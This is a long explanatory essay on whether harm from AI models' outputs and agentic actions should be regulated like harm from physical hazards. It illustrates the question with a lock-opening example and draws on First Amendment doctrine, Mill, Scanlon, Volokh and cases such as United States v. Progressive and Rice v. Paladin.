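# Should Harm from What AI Says Be Regulated Like Harm from Physical Capabilities?

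## What would it mean to regulate words as weapons are regulated?

AI models, including those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that learn from large amounts of data and then produce text, images, sound or code on request. People sometimes come to harm after a user follows a model's bad medical advice or gets its help with a crime. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026), an article for the American free-speech group FIRE, cites a tracker of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers.

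The lawsuits reflect a disagreement about what kind of harm AI speech causes. Governments license, inspect and sometimes ban dangerous things such as explosives, medicines and aircraft. They mostly don't regulate books about those things, and in the United States the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech, would prevent most attempts to do so. Neither approach suits AI models well, partly because harm connected with a model can come from three different sources.

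An *informational output* is text, code, sound or an image that a model produces for a person to read, see or use. An *agentic action* is something software does by carrying out what a model wrote, such as running a command or sending a payment. *Physical capability* is the power of an object, material, machine or trained skill to cause damage directly.

### One lock in five forms

Suppose somebody has worked out how to use a flaw in an electronic lock to open it without the right key. People can use that knowledge in several forms to open the door.

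| Form | Who acts last | What a rule could attach to |
|---|---|---|
| A page in a book | The reader, by hand | The text, its author and publisher, the break-in |
| A chatbot's answer | The user, by hand | The answer, the model's developer, the company that offers the chatbot, the break-in |
| A program | Whoever runs it | The code, its distribution, the act of running it |
| A command from an AI agent | The software | The agent's permissions, its connection to the lock, the firm that deployed it, the person who set the task |
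| A master key | Whoever turns it | Making, selling, mailing, carrying or using the key |

Whether the instructions come from a book or a chatbot, a person still has to understand the method, decide to use it and get it right. But a publisher can read every page before printing it, while a developer can't review every answer a model gives. Tone expects developers who fear lawsuits to block whole subjects instead. Unlike a book, a chatbot also lets a reader who gets stuck ask follow-up questions.

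A program that exploits a flaw in a lock is hard to classify. Anyone who reads code can learn about the flaw from it, but someone who doesn't understand the flaw can also open the lock by running the program on a phone next to the door. A program that a chatbot writes is an informational output until a person runs it.

The same model can also work as an agent, which means that a company has connected it to tools and other software executes what it writes. It may then produce exactly the characters it would have shown on a chat screen, but the door opens without anyone reading them. The only difference is what the model is connected to, so Tone expects the legal line between what an AI says and what it does to fall within single systems. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) recommends that regulators decide separately who may release a dangerous capability, who may authorise a concrete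 action, and what evidence must be kept afterwards. In the lock example, the developer would be responsible for releasing the capability, and the firm running the agent would be responsible for the command.

American law already treats some keys and lock-opening tools as dangerous equipment. The U.S. Code's *Title 39—Postal Service* bans car master keys, and the moulds for making them, from the mail. It allows lock-opening tools to be mailed only to recipients such as lock manufacturers, locksmiths, repossessors and car dealers. Anyone who knowingly mails a forbidden master key faces a fine or up to a year in prison under the U.S. Code's *Nonmailable locksmithing devices and motor vehicle master keys* (2021). Neither list includes books about how locks fail, but the ban does cover advertisements for master keys, so even a rule about objects can restrict words.

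An English court has blocked the publication of technical information for security reasons. In 2013, three researchers were about to publish a paper on weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a system many cars use to recognise their keys. According to Communications of the ACM, they had told EM, one of the companies concerned, in November 2012. Volkswagen went to court anyway. The judge acknowledged the value of academic free speech but weighed it against the security of millions of cars, and ordered the researchers not to publish key sections.

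In CITP's *British Court Blocks Publication of Car Security Paper* (2013), the computer scientist Ed Felten attributed the lawsuit to fear of embarrassment and thought the court's order mainly kept other researchers from learning what had gone wrong. A commenter under the post quoted the judgment, in which the judge had expressly rejected embarrassment as the purpose. The dispute was over whether the researchers had obtained one part of their material lawfully. The paper appeared two years late, as King and Henderson announced in *Message from the 22nd USENIX Security Symposium Program Chair* (2015).

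### The regulator's tools

A government can regulate dangerous things by banning possession, requiring a licence before release, imposing duties of care, making someone pay after an injury, or punishing the person who used the thing to do damage.

Laws routinely ban the possession of nerve agents and many drugs. American law rarely bans the possession of texts or pictures, and the main exception is child sexual abuse images.

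Licences are just as routine for hazardous technology, and some writers want to extend them to AI. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) models its proposal on the federal agencies that approve aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants. Developers would have to make a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, before development begins. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would introduce oversight in stages. Companies would first notify the government of their largest training runs and later submit risk assessments. In time they might need preapproval, as rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments already do. A licence to publish, however, is close to what the First Amendment's drafters meant to prevent. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024) traces the worry to English laws of the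 16th and 17th centuries, under which the state decided who could print and what they could print.

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Drivers owe one to pedestrians, and psychiatrists to their patients. American courts have generally refused to impose this duty on publishers of general information, as Tone recounts, although a few have let claims proceed where publishing the text came close to taking part in a crime.

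Liability for an injury takes two main forms. Under negligence, the injured person has to show that the defendant owed a duty and caused the injury by breaking it. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer is responsible for injury from a defective product, such as a car whose accelerator sticks, without proof of carelessness. Strict liability would also cover a book whose defective binding injured a reader, but courts have refused to extend it to the ideas in the book.

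Laws everywhere normally punish the person who uses information or a tool to commit a crime. A burglar is guilty whether he relied on a library book, a chatbot or a stolen key. This approach is harder to apply when an AI agent breaks in, since the person who set the task may never have wanted it to.

In the classic paper *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) named four factors for choosing between regulating a hazard in advance and relying on liability, which makes wrongdoers pay after harm occurs: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the wrongdoer could pay for the harm in full, whether the victim would ever sue, and what each system costs to run. Burglars, for example, are hard to find and seldom rich, which is a reason to control master keys in advance. Shavell would leave typical accidents mainly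 to liability and put direct constraints on serious hazards to health or the environment. A companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, shows that using both together is generally better than relying on either. None of the four factors depends on whether the hazard is a machine or a text, so Shavell's reasoning alone would also require a licence for a sufficiently dangerous book.

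### The First Amendment's vocabulary

American law does not extend the reasoning that far. Whether a restriction stands depends on two separate questions. The first, *coverage*, is whether the First Amendment applies at all. The second, *protection*, is whether the restriction fails when it does apply.

The First Amendment does not cover much of what people would ordinarily call speech. Shanor's *First Amendment Coverage* (2018) lists contracts, perjury, conspiracy and workplace harassment among the areas that courts have historically regulated without thinking of the First Amendment. Frederick Schauer's *The Boundaries of the First Amendment* explains that such laws are not put through a constitutional test at all. The line between uncovered and unprotected speech is not always clear. Shanor puts commercial fraud outside coverage, while the Congressional Research Service counts fraud as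 speech in an "unprotected" category, which the government can usually penalise, within limits. The status of model outputs is also unsettled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge was "not prepared to hold" at an early stage that they are speech.

Coverage often depends on the difference between speech and conduct, which gives governments an incentive to classify whatever they want to restrict as conduct. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) made that harder. Colorado had barred licensed counsellors from trying to change the sexual orientation or gender identity of minors, and defended the law as a regulation of treatment. The counsellor who sued only talked with clients. Eight of the nine justices held that, as applied to this counsellor, the law regulated speech, regardless of how the state labelled it. Justice Ketanji Brown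 Jackson dissented, arguing that a state keeps its power to regulate medical care even when the care consists of words.

The majority explained that a law affects speech only incidentally when the speech is bound up with a separate crime, such as an offer to sell contraband, or when the law restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its message. A ban on outdoor fires, for example, may stop a protester from burning a flag, but it applies to everyone else's fires too. A law against opening other people's locks resembles the fire ban, but a law against explaining how to open a lock does not, since it applies only because of what the words convey.

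That makes the second law *content-based*, meaning that it singles out speech by its subject or message. Such laws usually face *strict scrutiny*, which requires the government to prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Governments rarely meet this test. Content-neutral laws, such as a limit on the volume of a concert, usually face *intermediate scrutiny*, which requires an important interest and a reasonably close fit between the law and that interest. Courts also apply a form of intermediate scrutiny to restrictions on commercial advertising.

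The law leaves some room for such regulation. Justice Elena Kagan, who agreed with the result in *Chiles*, noted that Colorado had favoured one opinion over another, and that a law restricting speech on a subject without taking a side would be a harder case. Kagan was writing about health care, but a ban on lock-opening instructions would also restrict a subject without taking a side.

A *prior restraint* is a rule or order that stops expression before it happens, for instance by requiring a licence. American courts apply a strong presumption that prior restraints are invalid, whether they come from a licensing board or a court, so an American judge would have started with a presumption against granting Volkswagen's request. The ban on prior restraints has limits, though. A city may require permits for events in a park, and states license doctors and lawyers.

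The legal category can strongly influence a case before anyone weighs the danger, because it sets the level of scrutiny. Branum (2026) observes in *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?* that this level often determines who wins. Suppose a state forbids chatbots to explain how to pick a lock. If free speech protection doesn't cover the answers, the state needs only a rational reason for the ban, which it has. If the answers count as speech, the state has to prove that the danger is real, that the ban will materially reduce it, and, under strict scrutiny, that no less restrictive measure would work. Evidence that the method is already in every library could then defeat the law.

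The burden of proof also depends on the type of regulation. Under a licensing scheme, the developer must ask permission, although if the license covers speech, courts may require the government to go promptly to a judge and justify a refusal. In a lawsuit after an injury, the injured person carries the burden. The majority in *Chiles* relied on that difference when it contrasted Colorado's law with malpractice suits, where a patient must prove a breach of duty and an actual injury. But the First Amendment also limits damages for speech, which American courts have treated as government action since *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964.

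### Outputs, weights and access

A rule about the lock could also apply to different parts of an AI system. The narrowest rule would target the output, requiring the developer to prevent the model from explaining this lock. It would not affect any other answers, but it is plainly content-based and would deny the explanation to locksmiths as well as burglars.

Regulation could also target the *model weights*, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers release *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone may download. A ban on releasing weights doesn't target particular outputs, so it withholds the model's help with poetry and tax returns as well as with locks. A developer can change a model's future answers, but it cannot recall copies of the weights that people have already downloaded, so a rule on weights has to apply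 before release, much as a licence does.

The remaining target is access to a running model. The company keeps the weights on its own computers, and customers send requests over the internet. It can check who the customers are, watch for misuse and cut people off. A government can also order a model withdrawn, as the US Commerce Department did with two of Anthropic's in June 2026. The postal rule for lock-opening tools is easiest to apply to access, because a company that knows its customers can give a locksmith an answer that it refuses to everyone else. The drawback is that locksmiths must first prove they are locksmiths.

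## Why might harm done through words be treated differently?

Shavell's four factors give no reason to treat a dangerous text more leniently than a dangerous machine. Philosophers and lawyers who write about free speech have offered several reasons, and many of these writers start from a passage about grain merchants.

Corn dealers, who traded grain, were unpopular in 19th-century Britain because bread was expensive. John Stuart Mill (1859), in *On Liberty*, wrote that people should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor. But he thought the state could punish someone who said the same thing to an angry crowd outside a corn dealer's house, or passed it round the crowd on a placard. A newspaper reader has time to think, but the crowd may act at once, so expressing the opinion there becomes what Mill called a "positive instigation to some mischievous act".

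Mill accepted that words can do harm. Riley (2005), in *J. S. Mill's doctrine of freedom of expression*, reads him as treating speech much like trade: society may regulate it because it affects other people, but usually does better to leave it alone. Schauer, in *On the Relation Between Chapters One and Two*, likewise holds that speech deserves protection "despite the harm it could cause". Any argument for treating words more leniently than weapons therefore needs a better basis than the claim that words are harmless.

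The corn dealer example also leaves out a large part of the problem, which is speech that tells people how to do harm. The placard may move the crowd to attack the house, but it doesn't explain how to break in.

### Persuading and equipping

In *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a "Millian Principle". Under this principle, a government may not justify restricting speech on the grounds that it harms listeners by giving them false beliefs, or that it leads them to do something harmful by convincing them it is worth doing.

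Suppose one pamphlet argues that burgling the rich is just, and another explains how to open their locks. Under Scanlon's principle, the state can't ban the first on the grounds that it inspires burglaries, but it may at least consider banning the second. Scanlon's own example was a misanthropic inventor who discovers a simple way to make nerve gas at home. Scanlon thought the law could plainly stop the inventor from handing out the recipe.

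Scanlon's reason was that a state has only the powers its citizens could grant it while still regarding themselves as equal, autonomous and rational. Such citizens can let the state forbid burglary, but they can't let it keep arguments from them on the ground that they might be convinced, because then they would no longer be judging for themselves. Withholding the nerve gas recipe doesn't interfere with anyone's judgment in that way, since people can still decide for themselves whether poisoning others is wrong.

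One objection to Scanlon's principle, raised in lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2012), is that somebody who advises a bank robber may be no less responsible for the robbery than the driver of the getaway car. A persuasive friend may matter more than the driver, since there might have been no robbery without the friend. But Scanlon's principle doesn't depend on persuaders being less to blame. According to the notes, it is about which justifications a government may use, so a persuader can be morally guilty even if the state has no right to silence them.

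A harder problem is that the same text can both persuade readers and equip them to act. In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), the law professor Eugene Volokh gives many examples. An explanation of how easily people grow marijuana at home helps readers grow it, but it is also evidence that the ban can't work. A demonstration that fingerprint scanners are easy to fool helps intruders, but it is also the best argument against buying the scanners. Leaving out the details would weaken the argument, because few people are convinced by a critic who says a security system is easy to beat but isn't allowed to explain why. Scanlon's distinction therefore separates two ways a text can lead to harm, but it doesn't divide texts into two separate groups.

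In *Speech and Crime* (1980), the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt proposed almost absolute protection for most statements of fact and value. He would leave "situation-altering" utterances, which change people's situation rather than tell them something, outside the First Amendment. These include orders and agreements. An order to burgle a house would therefore get no protection, but an explanation of how its lock works would on its face be protected as a statement of fact, whereas Scanlon would have let the state consider banning it. Greenawalt's later book, *Speech, Crime, and the Uses of Language* (1989), is mainly about threats and requests to commit crimes, and according to Volokh it has only a few pages on information that helps criminals.

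Scanlon himself gave up the Millian Principle in *Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression* (1979). The principle seemed to rule out laws against deceptive advertising, for example, because the harm comes from people believing the advertisements. He concluded that he had been wrong to treat autonomy as a fixed limit on what governments may do. People want to judge for themselves, but they also want decent information, and restrictions sometimes help them get it. He now favored weighing the interests of speakers, audiences and bystanders, which could give different results for different kinds of speech.

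This weakens the protection for persuasion, which now depends on a balance of interests too. Restricting the nerve gas recipe is no harder than before, since bystanders have an obvious interest in not being gassed. The difference between persuading and equipping is still useful, but as one consideration among several. Godfrey-Smith (2026) still builds on the earlier view to argue for wide tolerance of expression, while acknowledging that Scanlon has mostly disowned it.

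### The person in between

Instructions for picking a lock lead to harm only if a reader decides to use them. One argument is that when a free and responsible person chooses to act on words and injures someone, the blame should fall on that person rather than on the source of the words.

But someone also has to choose to use a master key for a burglary. Many American states punish people who knowingly help a criminal, and lending a gun to a man who is about to rob a shop is a standard example. The robber's free choice doesn't excuse the lender. So the fact that someone else chooses to do the harm can't by itself explain why people who supply information should be treated more leniently than people who supply tools.

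Legal responsibility usually depends on what the supplier knows about the particular recipient. Volokh compares a shopkeeper who sells alcohol to a customer he knows is underage with a manufacturer who ships it to distributors in a college town. The manufacturer can be quite certain that minors will drink some of it, but only the shopkeeper breaks the law. The same distinction separates a burglar's friend who explains a lock to him from an author who explains it to thousands of strangers.

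The argument also assumes that the person who acts on the words understands what they are doing. It fits a burglar well, but not a patient who takes a dangerous dose because a trusted source got the number wrong, since the patient hasn't chosen the injury.

Relying on people not to misuse information works better when the possible harm is small. Most people who learn how to open a lock will never burgle anyone, and the police can deal with many of those who do. But with a working recipe for a weapon that could kill thousands, a single reader could cause a catastrophe, even if nearly everyone else who read it would never use it.

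### Useful facts and unreliable judges

A stronger reason to treat words more leniently is that facts that help people do harm are also useful to many innocent people. Volokh borrows the term *dual-use* from arms control, where it describes products with both military and civilian uses. Chemistry textbooks teach students but sometimes also help bomb-makers. Books on investigating murders help detectives but may also help murderers avoid being caught.

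Publishing a lock's flaws can help its owners as well as thieves. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a paper describing a weakness in many master-key systems, and argued that building owners should switch to better designs. When people publicised an easy way to open Kryptonite bicycle locks, the company first insisted that the locks still deterred thieves. It later offered free replacements and expected to send out more than 100,000. If experts are free to publish flaws and none has reported any, buyers also have some reason to trust the lock. They lose that reason if publishing flaws is illegal, because experts may have found flaws they can't report.

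Many dangerous objects have good uses too. Mill thought governments should ban poisons if their only use was murder. Since people also buy poison for innocent reasons, he preferred warning labels and a register in which the seller would record the buyer's name and address, what was sold and how much, and the purpose the buyer gave. So dual use is a reason to regulate both objects and writing carefully.

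Liability can discourage useful information more than it discourages useful products. A company that sells poison earns money from every customer who benefits, but an author who explains a flaw in a lock earns nothing from most of the people who become safer. Volokh points out that if such authors had to pay for every crime they made easier, without collecting anything for the crimes they prevented, many would stop writing.

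Governments are also bad at judging the value of information. Under the First Amendment, American courts generally refuse to let officials rank ideas by their value, partly because officials may be wrong and partly because citizens are entitled to decide for themselves. Officials are especially unreliable when the information concerns them. Volokh discusses librarians who receive a secret order to hand over readers' records. A criminal under investigation may flee if they publicise it, but if nobody can publicise such orders, the government has less reason to make sure they are justified.

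This argument is strongest when a rule would shield the people who make it. A ministry that can forbid discussion of weaknesses in its own computers will be tempted to hide its failures. It has less to gain from suppressing an explanation of how a padlock works, and even less from suppressing a nerve gas recipe. But an official has to decide which facts are as dangerous as the recipe, and that official may have something to hide.

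### When a reply is no use

A traditional answer to bad speech is more speech. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in a 1927 Supreme Court opinion that if there is time to expose falsehood through discussion, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence." Time for discussion also separates Mill's newspaper from his crowd.

Volokh explains why answering harmful speech with more speech works less well for instructions. A criminal typically needs a desire to commit the crime, the ability to do it, and either a belief that the risk is acceptable or a willingness to ignore it. Speech that praises crime increases the desire, usually slowly, and friends, teachers and newspapers can argue against it. Instructions supply the ability all at once. Other people may still persuade someone not to build a bomb, but they can't take away the knowledge of how to build it.

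The best response to dangerous information is often to fix the weakness it exposes. Publishing a flaw in a lock may do more good than harm, because people who learn about it can buy another lock. This works much less well when the fix is slow or impossible, as with information about how to damage people's lungs.

Mill's best-known defence of free discussion doesn't help here either. He argued that a silenced opinion might be true, and that even a false one helps people understand the truth by forcing them to defend it. But a recipe is dangerous because it is true, and one that doesn't work threatens few people except whoever tries it. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom challenges the common presumption that more knowledge is always better. He defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause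 harm".

*Types of information hazards* summarises Bostrom's categories, which cover more than recipes. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing people towards something that is already known. The last category is a reason to doubt the common defence that a fact is already in the library, since a reader may not know which book to open. But it is too broad to serve as a legal rule, because a manufacturer that warns customers about a faulty lock also draws burglars' attention to it. Bostrom proposed a taxonomy, so a government would still have to decide which hazards are worth preventing.

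Information is also hard to take back. After the lawsuit *Rice v. Paladin*, the publisher of a manual for contract killers agreed to stop selling it. Volokh then found at least eight free copies online. He suspects that suing the publisher made the book easier to get, because people posted copies to protest censorship, and some of them had little money to lose in a lawsuit. Shavell's question of whether a wrongdoer could pay for the harm matters here too, because liability has little effect on people who can't pay, and information easily spreads to them.

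This is a reason to act before dangerous information gets out, and not to bother afterwards. Volokh still expects restrictions to do some good. Criminals want instructions they can trust, especially when a mistake could kill them, and they have less reason to trust an underground copy than a book from a known organisation. Organised groups would probably find good instructions anyway, but some amateurs might give up. Restrictions also work better on a fact that few people know, such as a password, than on general knowledge.

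Some people make the simpler claim that speech does less damage than physical conduct. Schauer called this the "lesser harm hypothesis" and disputed it in *The Phenomenology of Speech and Harm* (1993). He was right to reject it as a general claim, because a false accusation that ends somebody's career can be worse than a punch, and a newspaper that prints a witness's address can get the witness killed. But this doesn't refute the earlier arguments, which concern how harm from words happens and how well governments can prevent it. A government might have good reason to tolerate a serious harm if the only way to stop it would suppress a great deal of useful speech.

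### Volokh's three exceptions

Volokh tries to turn these considerations into a rule. He starts with *crime-facilitating speech*, meaning any communication that gives people information that makes a crime easier or safer to commit, whether or not the speaker intends it. He would protect such speech unless it substantially helps criminals and also falls under one of three exceptions:

- The speaker tells one person or a few people, knowing that they are likely to use the information for a crime.
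- The information has almost no lawful use, even if the speaker publishes it to everyone. Volokh's examples are social security numbers and computer passwords.
- The information could contribute to an extraordinary disaster, such as a nuclear or biological attack. Volokh has in mind tens of thousands of deaths in a single incident.

He is confident about the first exception and tentative about the other two. He made the third so narrow because he thought free speech always involves some danger. The United States had more than 17,000 homicides a year when he was writing, and he accepted that protecting speech might add a few more. But he didn't think the ordinary rules were adequate for the possibility of a plague.

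Volokh rejected two simpler rules. One would punish everyone who knows that their words will help some criminal, which would include publishers of chemistry textbooks once the police told them that a bomb-maker owned a copy. The other would punish only people who intend to help, which would miss protesters who repost banned manuals and would encourage juries to guess at authors' motives. His own rule depends on the audience, the information's other uses and how bad the result could be.

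Under this rule, a book that explains how to open a particular kind of lock is protected, because its publisher can't tell burglars from locksmiths, the information has many lawful uses, and a burglary does far less harm than a plague. A federal appeals court reached a similar result in *Chicago Lock Co. v. Fanberg* (1982), when it refused to block manuals that helped people make keys for certain locks.

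The result changes when a retired burglar gives the same explanation to a friend who is planning a break-in. In Volokh's version, the burglar urges his friend to give up crime and doesn't want any of the money, but he loses protection because he knows what his friend will do with the advice. The result may also change if somebody posts the entry code for a specific house, which is much like a password because a stranger has almost no lawful use for it. The third exception wouldn't apply to an ordinary house, but it might apply if the lock protected a stock of smallpox virus. Volokh mentions security gaps at nuclear power plants as a case people would argue about.

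A chatbot's answer is harder to classify because the company behind it serves huge numbers of strangers, as a publisher does, but each answer goes to one person, who may have explained why they want it. Suppose a user says that the neighbours are away and asks how to open their lock. If a friend answered, this would be a simple case under the first exception. But the exception depends on what the speaker knows, and perhaps nobody at the company has read the message. Volokh was writing about human speakers in 2005. The company is much more like the retired burglar if its staff read the conversation and let it continue.

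Volokh argues for protecting dual-use books partly because their distributors often have no way to separate good readers from bad ones. A chatbot company whose customers have accounts can ask them who they are and what they want, much like Mill's poison seller with his register. That weakens the case for treating its answers exactly like a book. However, people who must identify themselves may stop asking embarrassing but lawful questions.

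Volokh deliberately left open whether restricting software, such as the lock-opening program, should count as restricting its content. His rule applies to the plain-English explanation either way, because the explanation is dangerous only because a person can understand it. When an AI agent opens the lock itself, there is no listener whose intentions could matter under the rule.

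## When may American law stop or punish dangerous information?

Volokh's three exceptions are one scholar's proposal. American judges have made their own rules, mostly in cases about newspapers, manuals and political speeches. Those rules depend first on timing, because the government needs a much better reason to stop a publication than to punish the publisher afterwards.

### Stopping publication in advance

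In 1927 the Minneapolis newspaper *The Saturday Press* ran nine issues accusing the police chief and other officials of neglecting their duties or colluding with gangsters. Minnesota let judges close a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and a judge closed this one. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that order in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes regarded the law as censorship because a publisher could stay in business only by persuading a judge that his stories were true and that he had printed them for good reasons. Officials who thought the paper had lied about them could still sue for libel.

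Hughes allowed for exceptions. He wrote that nobody would question a wartime government's power to stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships or the location of troops. He also mentioned obscenity and incitement to violence. None of these was at issue in the case, so the troopship remark was an aside, and Hughes offered no test for what else might be similar enough to qualify.

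The Supreme Court showed how narrow the exception was in 1971, when it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam. Eight years later, a judge did find information comparable to troop movements. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for the magazine *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine asked the Department of Energy to check the article's technical details. The department answered that a significant part was secret and offered to help rewrite it, and the government sued when the magazine refused. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin barred the magazine from publishing the technical portions. Judge Robert Warren believed this was the first order of its kind in American history.

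The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, along with some data on nuclear materials, unless the government has declassified them. A private citizen's weapon design is therefore secret as soon as it exists, so lawyers call such data "born secret". *Born Classified* (Goodale, 1979) pointed out that the government didn't have to show that anyone had classified Morland's information or leaked it. It only had to show that the information met the definition and that the publisher had, as the act requires, "reason to believe" that the data would be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage.

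Morland said that all his information came from unclassified sources. The government replied that scattered public facts can become secret when somebody combines them. Warren found that some of the facts were public, but that nobody had published a correct description of the American design. He also gave weight to Morland's skill in asking the right questions and recognising which facts mattered.

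Warren didn't think the article would let anybody build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, since that takes a large industry and many scientists. He worried that it would help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. More than 25 years after the first American test, only five countries had the weapon. He also distinguished the article from the Pentagon Papers, which were historical documents. No specific statute covered them, and publishing them seemed to threaten little beyond embarrassment.

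Warren gave heavy weight to the consequences of a mistake. Wrongly stopping the article would damage free speech, but people can usually repair that damage later, while wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war. This argument is powerful for hydrogen bombs but hard to limit to them, because officials can describe some route to disaster for many kinds of technical information. The Federation of American Scientists, which urged the two sides to settle, told the court that similar disputes might arise over recombinant DNA.

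The order lasted about six months. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, the Department of Energy classified their letter and seven newspapers printed it anyway. Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer, then explained the secret in a letter to another senator, and a Madison newspaper printed the letter in full. The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported that the Justice Department gave up the case the day after Hansen's letter was printed. By then the case had cost the magazine $150,000. The article appeared in November.

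An appeals court vacated the order without endorsing or rejecting Warren's reasoning, and a district judge's opinion doesn't bind other judges. The born-secret rule is still law, but nobody knows whether the Supreme Court would let the government use it against a private citizen who worked out the secret alone.

### Punishing advocacy and punishing help

Punishment after publication isn't subject to the presumption against prior restraints, but other limits apply. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Availability of Bombmaking Information* (1997), a report to Congress, distinguishes among advocacy of crime, general publication of lawfully obtained information, and speech that forms part of an act, such as helping someone commit a crime.

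The leading case on advocacy is *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, invited a television reporter to a rally and spoke on camera of possible revenge against the government. Ohio convicted him under a law against advocating violence as a means of political reform. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction and struck down the law. It held that a state may punish advocacy of crime only when the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to produce it. Brandenburg's talk of revenge at some unspecified time didn't meet that test. The rule resembles Mill's distinction between the newspaper and the placard outside the corn dealer's house.

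A strict requirement of imminence works badly for instructions. Volokh points out that instructions mostly appeal to people who plan, not to angry crowds. Someone who learns to build a sophisticated bomb months before an attack is at least as dangerous as someone who learns the day before, so the requirement would protect nearly every manual.

Courts have dealt with dangerous information by applying the principle from *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949) that the First Amendment doesn't protect words used as an integral part of a crime. In that case, unionised ice sellers had picketed a Missouri company to make it stop supplying their non-union competitors, an arrangement that state law made a crime, and the Supreme Court upheld an order against the picketing. The same principle is why people can go to prison for conspiracy or extortion even if all they did was talk. It only makes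 sense when the speech serves some separate crime. Otherwise a legislature could outlaw a book and then call the book an integral part of breaking that law.

Lower courts have applied the principle to people who teach others how to break the law. In one case, a man sold mail-order instructions for making illegal drugs to customers he had never met, and the court held that the First Amendment did not automatically give him a defence. In another, involving a tax protester who ran seminars, the jury had to consider the First Amendment where he might only have been complaining about unfair tax laws, but not where he had helped people prepare false returns.

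The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, relied on both cases in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997). In 1993 a man hired James Perry to kill his former wife and their disabled son, and Perry killed them and a third person. He had bought a manual for contract killers called *Hit Man* and followed many of its instructions. The victims' relatives sued the publisher, Paladin, for aiding and abetting the murders. The trial judge dismissed the case, partly because the book didn't incite anybody to imminent crime. The appeals court reversed and sent the case back for trial. It held that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy, whereas the book taught techniques.

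Paladin had made the case much easier for the families. It wanted a ruling that the First Amendment protected the book regardless of the publisher's intentions, so for that motion it conceded that it both knew and intended that criminals would use the book to plan and carry out murder for hire (quoted in Taylor, *A Constitutional Suicide Pact?*). Paladin later explained that it had meant only that it knew some buyers would be criminals. The Fourth Circuit held Paladin to its original words, and added that a jury could infer intent anyway from the book's stated purpose, its enthusiasm for murder and the way Paladin advertised it.

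Few publishers will concede as much as Paladin did in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*. The court thought the First Amendment might sometimes prevent liability when a publisher with a large and varied audience merely knows, or could foresee, that somebody may misuse the information. Media companies feared lawsuits over copycat crimes, and the court answered that a film-maker whose audience imitates a robbery has not normally meant to help robbers (edited opinion in Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013). It left open whether a publisher who knows a great deal about likely misuse, but does not intend it, could be liable.

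### Teaching people to make bombs

Congress spent four years on the same problem. Within hours of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, somebody posted a recipe for a similar bomb online, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed to punish anyone who taught people to make explosives while intending or knowing that the information "will be used" for a crime. Critics doubted the ban was constitutional, and legitimate explosives manufacturers were also worried. Congress dropped the ban and asked the Justice Department for a study instead.

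The department advised Congress to narrow the proposal. According to papers of the White House Domestic Policy Council, the narrower version would cover people who spread the information only if they intended a crime or knew that a particular recipient intended one. Prosecutors could bring fewer cases under this version, but the papers describe it as more likely to be constitutional.

Congress passed the narrower ban in 1999 as section 842(p) of the federal criminal code. It covers teaching, demonstrating or distributing information about making or using explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction. Doing so is a crime if the person intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence, or gives it to someone they know intends to use it for one. Either offence carries up to 20 years in prison.

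The second offence is narrower than Feinstein's because the speaker must know of somebody else's present intent, not a future event. The opinion in *U.S. v. Coronado*, which discusses the Justice Department's report, explains this requirement. Someone who writes a chemistry textbook may be certain that some reader will eventually misuse it, but doesn't know what any reader is planning.

How dangerous the information is makes little legal difference. The same two offences, with the same maximum sentence, cover instructions for a pipe bomb and for a nuclear weapon. Someone who gives a would-be bomber a mediocre recipe from the library may be guilty, but someone who publishes accurate instructions out of curiosity or as a protest commits neither offence, however dangerous the instructions are.

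### Helping, threatening and encouraging

The Supreme Court has upheld at least one law that punishes people for teaching harmless things. Federal law forbids anyone to knowingly give "material support", including training and expert advice, to foreign groups that the government has designated as terrorist. An American organisation, the Humanitarian Law Project, wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), six justices held that the government could forbid this. They reasoned that peaceful help frees a group's resources for violence and makes the group look more legitimate.

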